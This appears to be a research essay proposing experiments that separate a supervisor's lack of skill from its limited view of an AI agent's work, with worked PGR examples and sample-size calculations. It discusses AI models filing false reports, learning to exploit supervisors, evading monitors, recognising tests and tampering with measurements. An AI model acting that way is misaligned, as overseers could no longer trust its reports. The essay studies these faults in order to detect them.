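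An agent may produce hundreds of completions, or single model responses, during one task, so a tiny rate of such attempts per completion can mean a noticeable rate per task. If each task took 500 completions and each completion had an independent 0.01 percent chance of an attempt, about 5 percent of tasks would contain at least one. Attempts probably cluster in a few difficult tasks, which would make the true share lower.

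Published incidents are also a selected sample. OpenAI presented the false research draft as one of three examples from its monitoring. The draft shows that the model can make such a claim, but readers can't estimate how often it does so without knowing how many similar drafts were accurate and how many false ones the monitor missed. Faults that leave no trace in the log or the chain of thought are the least likely to appear in incident reports, and they are also the faults that a supervisor with a limited view would be least likely to catch.

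METR found Sol's obvious misconduct reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI could detect and report it. It warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's findings about Astra, published just over two months later, are consistent with either better behavior or learned evasion. Astra received fewer flags, but it was also harder to monitor and more often recognized that it was being tested. The evidence that it can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. Its better results in the search test also suggest that much of the improvement is real, since they don't depend on reading its reasoning. According to METR, ordinary pre-release testing can't establish whether a model has learned to avoid detection, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

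## How the experiments would need to be redesigned

Researchers could use existing studies for most of the design of an experiment that separates a supervisor's lack of skill from its inability to inspect the agent's work. Carro and colleagues varied skill by keeping the debater the same and changing only the judges, but neither the debater nor the judges used tools, and no model learned from the verdicts. Cui and colleagues varied what a grader could inspect, but their grader was at least as capable as the agent. Ye and colleagues trained a strong agent on a weaker agent's attempts, but the environment scored those attempts.

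*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) classifies verifiers by whether they read the trajectory or the final state, and by whether they are checks written in advance or language models. Researchers have tried all four combinations for judging whether an agent completed its task. This classification groups weak and strong language models together, so it doesn't vary the verifier's skill either.

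The following design is a proposal. It combines these parts, and nobody appears to have run it.

### Two levels of skill and two views

The experiment needs four supervisors, each training its own copy of the same strong model.

| | Full trajectory | Report-only view |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Lacks neither skill nor sight | Lacks only sight |
| Weak supervisor | Lacks only skill | Lacks both |

1. The researchers divide the tasks into a training set and a test set. They write a state check for every test task and keep the checks and their results from all supervisors.
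2. Each copy of the strong model attempts the training tasks and writes a report on each attempt.
3. Its supervisor approves or rejects each attempt from the assigned view.
4. The copy trains on these verdicts and then makes new attempts for the same supervisor to judge. This continues for several rounds, with the same training method for all four copies.
5. Every copy attempts the test tasks, and the state checks score the results.

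The repeated rounds matter because an agent can learn to write more persuasive reports only if its supervisor keeps judging new ones. The researchers could train a second set of agents on the first round of verdicts alone. If these agents did better than those trained for several rounds, the extra rounds had probably taught the others to exploit their supervisors.

The software should enforce each view. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for writing verifiers automatically, offers a model. Each benchmark has a contract that lists exactly which evidence a verifier will receive, such as the messages and the database before and after the run. A verifier that tries to read anything else can't run. In the crossed design, the contract for a report-only supervisor would list only the task and the report.

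For the state checks, researchers could adapt the verifier in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated environments. It compares the agent's write actions, which change the environment, with the smallest set that the task requires, and does not limit read actions. Its verdicts matched the labels on 98 percent of 450 trajectories. Because the verifier requires the number of calls to each tool to match, a similar check should catch the sales agent's unrequested change to the sales table. It would not catch the choice of the wrong table, because that was a read action.

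To score an agent's explanation of why a company's sales fell, the researchers could invent the company and choose the cause. They could then mark the explanation right or wrong by comparing it with that cause. Since agents can exploit verifiers, people should also inspect a random sample of the runs that pass.

### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose the weak agent completes 40 percent of the test tasks, and the strong model completes 80 percent after training with an expert who sees full trajectories. The strong ceiling is then 80 percent.

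| Supervisor | View | Student's score | Performance gap recovered (PGR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Full trajectory | 80 | 1.00 |
| Weak supervisor | Full trajectory | 68 | (68 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.70 |
| Expert | Report-only | 60 | (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.50 |
| Weak supervisor | Report-only | 52 | (52 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.30 |

The supervisor's lack of skill alone lowers the student's score by 12 points, or 0.30 of the gap. The report-only view alone lowers it by 20 points, or 0.50 of the gap. If the two losses added up, the student of the weak supervisor with the report-only view would score 80 − 12 − 20 = 48, for a PGR of 0.20. It scores 52, so the interaction is 4 points, or 0.10 of the gap.

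The interaction is positive because the restricted view, which removes the trajectory, lowers the performance of the expert's student by 20 points and that of the weak supervisor's student by 16. A supervisor who understands only part of a trajectory loses less information without it.

This interpretation depends on the scale. Hiding the trajectory halves the expert's PGR, from 1.00 to 0.50. Halving the weak supervisor's PGR would take it from 0.70 to 0.35, but it falls to 0.30. The two deficits overlap when measured in points but make each other slightly worse when measured as proportions. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results and publish all four scores.

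An expert who sees the full trajectory may still miss faults. The researchers could test this by training another copy of the model on state checks written for the training tasks. If that copy scored 90, it would be a better ceiling, and the expert's PGR with full trajectories would fall to 0.80. The other three PGRs would fall to 0.56, 0.40 and 0.24.

### How well the supervisor thinks the student is doing

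Suppose the weak supervisor with the report-only view also judges its student's test runs and approves 75 percent of them, while the state checks show that only 52 percent succeeded. The supervisor then overrates the student by 23 percentage points. The experiment should report this difference as a second outcome because a developer who relied on the supervisor would see only the 75 percent figure.

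The excess is J_obs − J in the notation of Lang and colleagues. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, so different mistakes can produce the same figure. On 100 tasks, the supervisor might approve all 52 successes and 23 failures, or 42 successes and 33 failures. In the second case, it also teaches the student to avoid some good work. The researchers should therefore report each supervisor's approval rates for successes and failures separately.

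They also need to measure the excess before training. If the strong model initially scored 50 and the supervisor rated it 70, then 20 of the 23 points were there from the start and training added only 3. An excess that grows during training is much better evidence that the agent has learned to look good.

Researchers can look for this incentive before they train anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compares a judge's confidence in a true answer after an agent has argued for it with the judge's confidence in a false answer after an agent has argued for that instead. For a tool-using agent, researchers could take a failed run and write two reports, one that admits the failure and one that claims success. If the supervisor usually gives the false report a higher score, training will reward false reports.

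### Choosing the weak baseline

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor and student did the same task, so the supervisor's score was an obvious baseline. An agent's supervisor grades work it may be unable to do itself, so its grading accuracy can be very different from its own success rate as an agent.

The weak score in the PGR has to measure performance on the tasks, because using grading accuracy makes the PGR meaningless. If the weak supervisor in the worked example graded 83 percent of runs correctly, its student with full trajectories would have a PGR of (68 − 83) / (80 − 83) = 5.

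A reasonable baseline is the weak model's own score after it trains as an agent on the same tasks, with its own verdicts as the reward. This shows what the supervisor could achieve without the strong model. Unlike the score of Ye and colleagues' weak agent, it doesn't depend on expert demonstrations. If the supervisor is a person, the baseline is that person's score with the same tools and a fixed amount of time. The expert's students and the weak supervisor's students need the same baseline, or their PGRs won't be comparable.

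The strong model's score before training is just as important. Suppose it starts at 50.

| Supervisor and view | Student's score | PGR, measured from the weak agent's 40 | Share recovered, measured from the strong model's 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, full trajectory | 68 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Expert, report-only | 60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Weak supervisor, report-only | 52 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Nearly all of the last student's PGR of 0.30 comes from the strong model's ability before any supervision. If the strong model had started at 55, the student's PGR would still be 0.30, even though training had made the model worse.

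An agent may also improve just by practicing. To measure that, researchers could train another copy on verdicts shuffled among the runs. Any improvement in that copy can't be due to the supervisor's judgment.

### Sandwiching under each view

A sandwiching experiment needs matching conditions.

| Condition | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert alone | The participant does the task without the agent | The participant's own ability |
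| Agent alone | The researchers accept the agent's work without checking it | What blind trust would achieve |
| Non-expert with agent, report-only view | The participant can question and redirect the agent but sees only its reports | Help without sight |
| Non-expert with agent, full trajectory | The same, with every tool call and response available | Help with sight |
| Expert with full access | A specialist directs the agent and can inspect everything | The standard to reach |

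A state check scores the finished work in every condition. Participants also say how confident they are, because many people in earlier studies trusted wrong results. Adding an expert who sees only reports would complete the crossed design used in the training experiment.

The assisted non-experts must do better than both the unaided non-experts and the agent alone. "A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols" explains that the second comparison is necessary because current models are usually truthful. A weak judge who simply trusts a strong model may be right more often than with any oversight method, even though this provides no oversight. The test set should therefore include many runs in which the agent fails, and researchers should report those results separately.

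The experiment by Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answers as they worked. A new experiment should instead have participants practice on a different task beforehand, as the researchers suggested. It should also randomize the order of assisted and unassisted questions. The original participants answered all the assisted questions first, so any learning would have made the model's help look less useful than it was. Each participant should see a given task under only one view, since a person who has read the trajectory can't forget it before judging the report.

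Bowman and colleagues proposed a fuller experiment than the one they ran. Non-experts would keep retraining the model until they were satisfied with it, and experts would then compare it with a model they had carefully supervised themselves. With agents, researchers could train a student on the assisted non-experts' verdicts and measure its performance gap recovered (PGR) to see whether better judgments also produced a better agent.

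### Controls for agents

Judging a full trajectory takes longer than judging a report. If a report takes 2 minutes and a trajectory takes 20, a supervisor can judge 3,000 reports or 300 trajectories in 100 hours. Having the report-only and full-trajectory supervisors each judge 300 runs isolates the effect of seeing the trajectory. Giving each of them 100 hours instead tests which use of the time produces a better agent. The report-only supervisor could do worse with equal runs but better with equal hours, because 100 hours is enough to judge ten times as many reports as trajectories.

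*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) made this kind of comparison on text tasks by pricing all labels in an invented currency, where one high-quality label costs $1. In one comparison, a weak label cost an extra $0.10. With agents, the price of a label should also include computing costs and the time needed to set up an environment for inspection.

The full trajectory must come from a certified log because the agent under review writes part of its own trajectory, as "Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World" notes. Without certification, the experiment would partly test whether supervisors can spot forged tool results.

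The tasks must also include steps that matter but don't show in the report. In one of that paper's examples, an agent sends a slide deck to the group the user named, and the trajectory looks like routine internal email. But the group includes an address outside the company, which a grader can find only by looking up the members. That example would be a good test of a state check but a poor test of the full trajectory. The researchers should therefore run a pilot in which experts judge the same runs from the report alone and from the full trajectory. Tasks on which the trajectory makes a large difference to their judgments belong in the main test. A smaller set of tasks on which it makes no difference is also useful, because if the report-only students do worse on those too, something other than the missing trajectory must be responsible.

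A student could learn to work carefully with one database but still not know how to use others. Some test tasks should therefore require tools that never appeared in training, such as a calendar for an agent that trained only on databases and files. If the advantage of full trajectories disappears with new tools, the supervisor probably taught the student specific habits rather than general care. Researchers should also compare faults that the supervisor could see during training with faults it could not, because a student that avoids only the visible ones has learned to miss the same faults as its supervisor.

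Giving a supervisor tools can improve both how well it reasons and how much it can observe. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that are themselves agents, puts the judge in a live environment after the run and tells it to rely more on what it finds there than on the text of the trajectory. Simply comparing judges with and without tools wouldn't show whether the tools improved the judge's reasoning or let it observe more.

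*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a system in which a judge decides what needs checking and a second model, the probe, inspects the computer and reports its findings. The judge sees only these findings, not the full record of the inspection. To separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of choosing what to investigate, researchers could give the same findings to another judge that has no probe. If both judges were equally accurate, most of the benefit would come from the evidence. If the judge with the probe were more accurate, choosing what to investigate would also matter. To isolate the effect of the judge's skill, researchers could replace the judge with a weaker model and keep the findings the same.

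*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a different system with the same name and provides cases for such a test. In one, a user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other graders approved the run, but the stored files showed the mistake. In another, both graders rejected a successful run because only the app's database showed that the playback queue was in the right order. A supervisor that can't see all the evidence can therefore reject successful runs as well as approve failed ones.

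Inspecting the environment must not change the evidence. The judge in "Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World" can only read the environment. In the system with the separate probe, each inspection starts from the state the previous one left, so an accidental change could distort later checks. A crossed experiment should run the state check first, then give each supervisor a fresh copy of the environment.

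### An earlier design with trusted and untrusted evidence

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a text version of a related experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Measurement tampering means making the measurements of an outcome look good when the outcome is bad. Each item in their four datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a correct answer. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the correct answer. In the untrusted set, they can all be positive when the correct answer is no, which the researchers call a fake positive.

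The simplest dataset consists of short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. Each program contains code to protect the diamond and code to steal it. Three measurements then check the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether their printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the thief swaps the diamond for a rock of the same hardness, while other lines of code set the shine to the right value and replace the printed description. The training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 percent are fake positives.

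The model being tested learns from the texts and measurements but never receives correct answers for the untrusted set. Its score is the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Another model trains on the correct answers and serves as the strong ceiling. The experiment has a supervisor with flawed evidence, a student and a strong ceiling, although the student only classifies texts.

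One technique treats disagreement between measurements as a sign that something interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize such disagreement from the model's internal activations, then used it to identify cases in which interference had fooled every measurement. This worked best on stories about an AI system that has to meet a profit target, though it stayed well below the ceiling. On programs that may pass their tests despite being wrong, no technique closed much of the gap. For the diamond results, Roger and colleagues write in the main text that no technique comes close to the ceiling, but their summary table lists four that do.

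For agents, the trusted set would consist of runs that a supervisor has inspected in full, and the untrusted set of runs that the supervisor knows only from their reports. A fifth student in the crossed design could learn from a mixture of the two. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for the best balance between full views, which are harder to obtain, and partial ones, which are easier. Testing the mixed student would show how much of the 20-point loss from the supervisor's limited view a few full inspections could recover.

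How researchers choose the trusted runs matters. In Roger and colleagues' function dataset, the trusted programs were those with at most four lines, so they were also the easiest. With agents, fully inspecting randomly chosen runs would let the supervisor see each common kind of fault some of the time, which Lang and Forré's theory requires. This would help supervisors who miss faults because they normally see only part of a run. If supervisors can understand only short runs, random selection won't help, and the experiment should test whether what the student learns from short runs carries over to long ones.

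Roger and colleagues created the discrepancies by hand and used fixed datasets, without training a model to tamper. In the crossed design, the fake successes would come from the agents' own attempts and could become more or less frequent during training.

### How many tasks the experiment needs

PGR is a ratio of differences between scores, so small errors in the scores can change it a lot. Suppose the weak agent and the student each attempt 100 independently drawn tasks, and both succeed about half the time. Suppose also that the researchers already know the gap between the weak agent and the ceiling is 20 points.

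Each success rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The difference between two independent rates has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. Dividing that by the 20-point gap gives the PGR a standard error of about 0.35. A measured PGR of 0.5 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.2. That range includes both a student that did no better than its weak supervisor and one that beat the ceiling.

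To reduce the standard error to 0.1, the researchers must measure the difference to within 2 points. The number of tasks is therefore

n = 2 × 0.25 / 0.02² = 1,250

Experiments with a larger gap need far fewer tasks. About 313 would be enough for the 40-point gap in the worked example. Researchers also have to estimate the gap. With 100 tasks per model, a true gap of 20 points could plausibly be measured as 10 or 30, which would double the PGR or reduce it by a third.

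Giving both agents the same tasks removes some of the noise, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models task by task for this reason. When two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula implies that this halves the variance of the difference between them, although the paper's own example gives a reduction of only one third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference on shared tasks is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. That is also half of what independent samples would give, so the experiment would need 625 tasks.

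Repeated runs average out the variation between one attempt and the next, but not the variation between tasks. Wang found that the first kind is usually larger in paired comparisons. If it accounts for half of the remaining variance, five runs per task give these figures:

| Design | Tasks for a standard error of 0.1 | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each agent, one run per task | 1,250 | 1,250 |
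| Same tasks for both agents, one run per task | 625 | 625 |
| Same tasks for both agents, five runs per task | 375 | 1,875 |

Compared with the second design, repeating runs requires fewer tasks but three times as many runs. This makes sense if writing a task and its state check costs more than running the agent several more times, which may often be true in this experiment.

How much repetition helps also depends on the agent and the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding model on 32 test items. The model passed 15 items every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 50 computer tasks five times. With the standard controls, it fully completed 42 tasks every time and never fully completed six, so further runs would add little.

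A single run per task can mislead when results vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of an unchanged agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. If the gap between weak and strong performance is 20 points, a 6-point difference changes PGR by 0.3. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis by Bjarnason et al. implies that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36.

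These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but twenty tasks that use the same simulated shop may all be hard for the same reason. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions can more than triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study, which found that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

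More test tasks also don't reduce the variation between training runs. If chance in training typically puts two students of the same supervisor about 3 points from their average, that alone adds 0.15 to the uncertainty in a PGR with a 20-point gap. The researchers should therefore train several students under each supervisor. "A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models" uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference chance can produce. The equivalent here is comparing students that had the same supervisor and view.

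The crossed design uses tasks efficiently because every student contributes to both main comparisons. In the worked example, students whose supervisors saw full trajectories average 74, and those whose supervisors saw only reports average 56. With 100 independently drawn tasks per student, that 18-point difference has a standard error of about 4.7 points, as does the 10-point difference between the expert's students and the weak supervisor's. Ignoring variation between training runs, this would be enough tasks to detect the effect of seeing full trajectories, and would give a slightly better than even chance of detecting the effect of supervisor skill.

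The interaction is much harder to measure because its standard error would be about 9.3 points, more than twice the 4-point effect. By Miller's sample-size formula, detecting the effect with 80 percent probability would take about 4,250 tasks per student. A first experiment should therefore measure the separate effects of skill and sight and treat its estimate of the interaction as rough.
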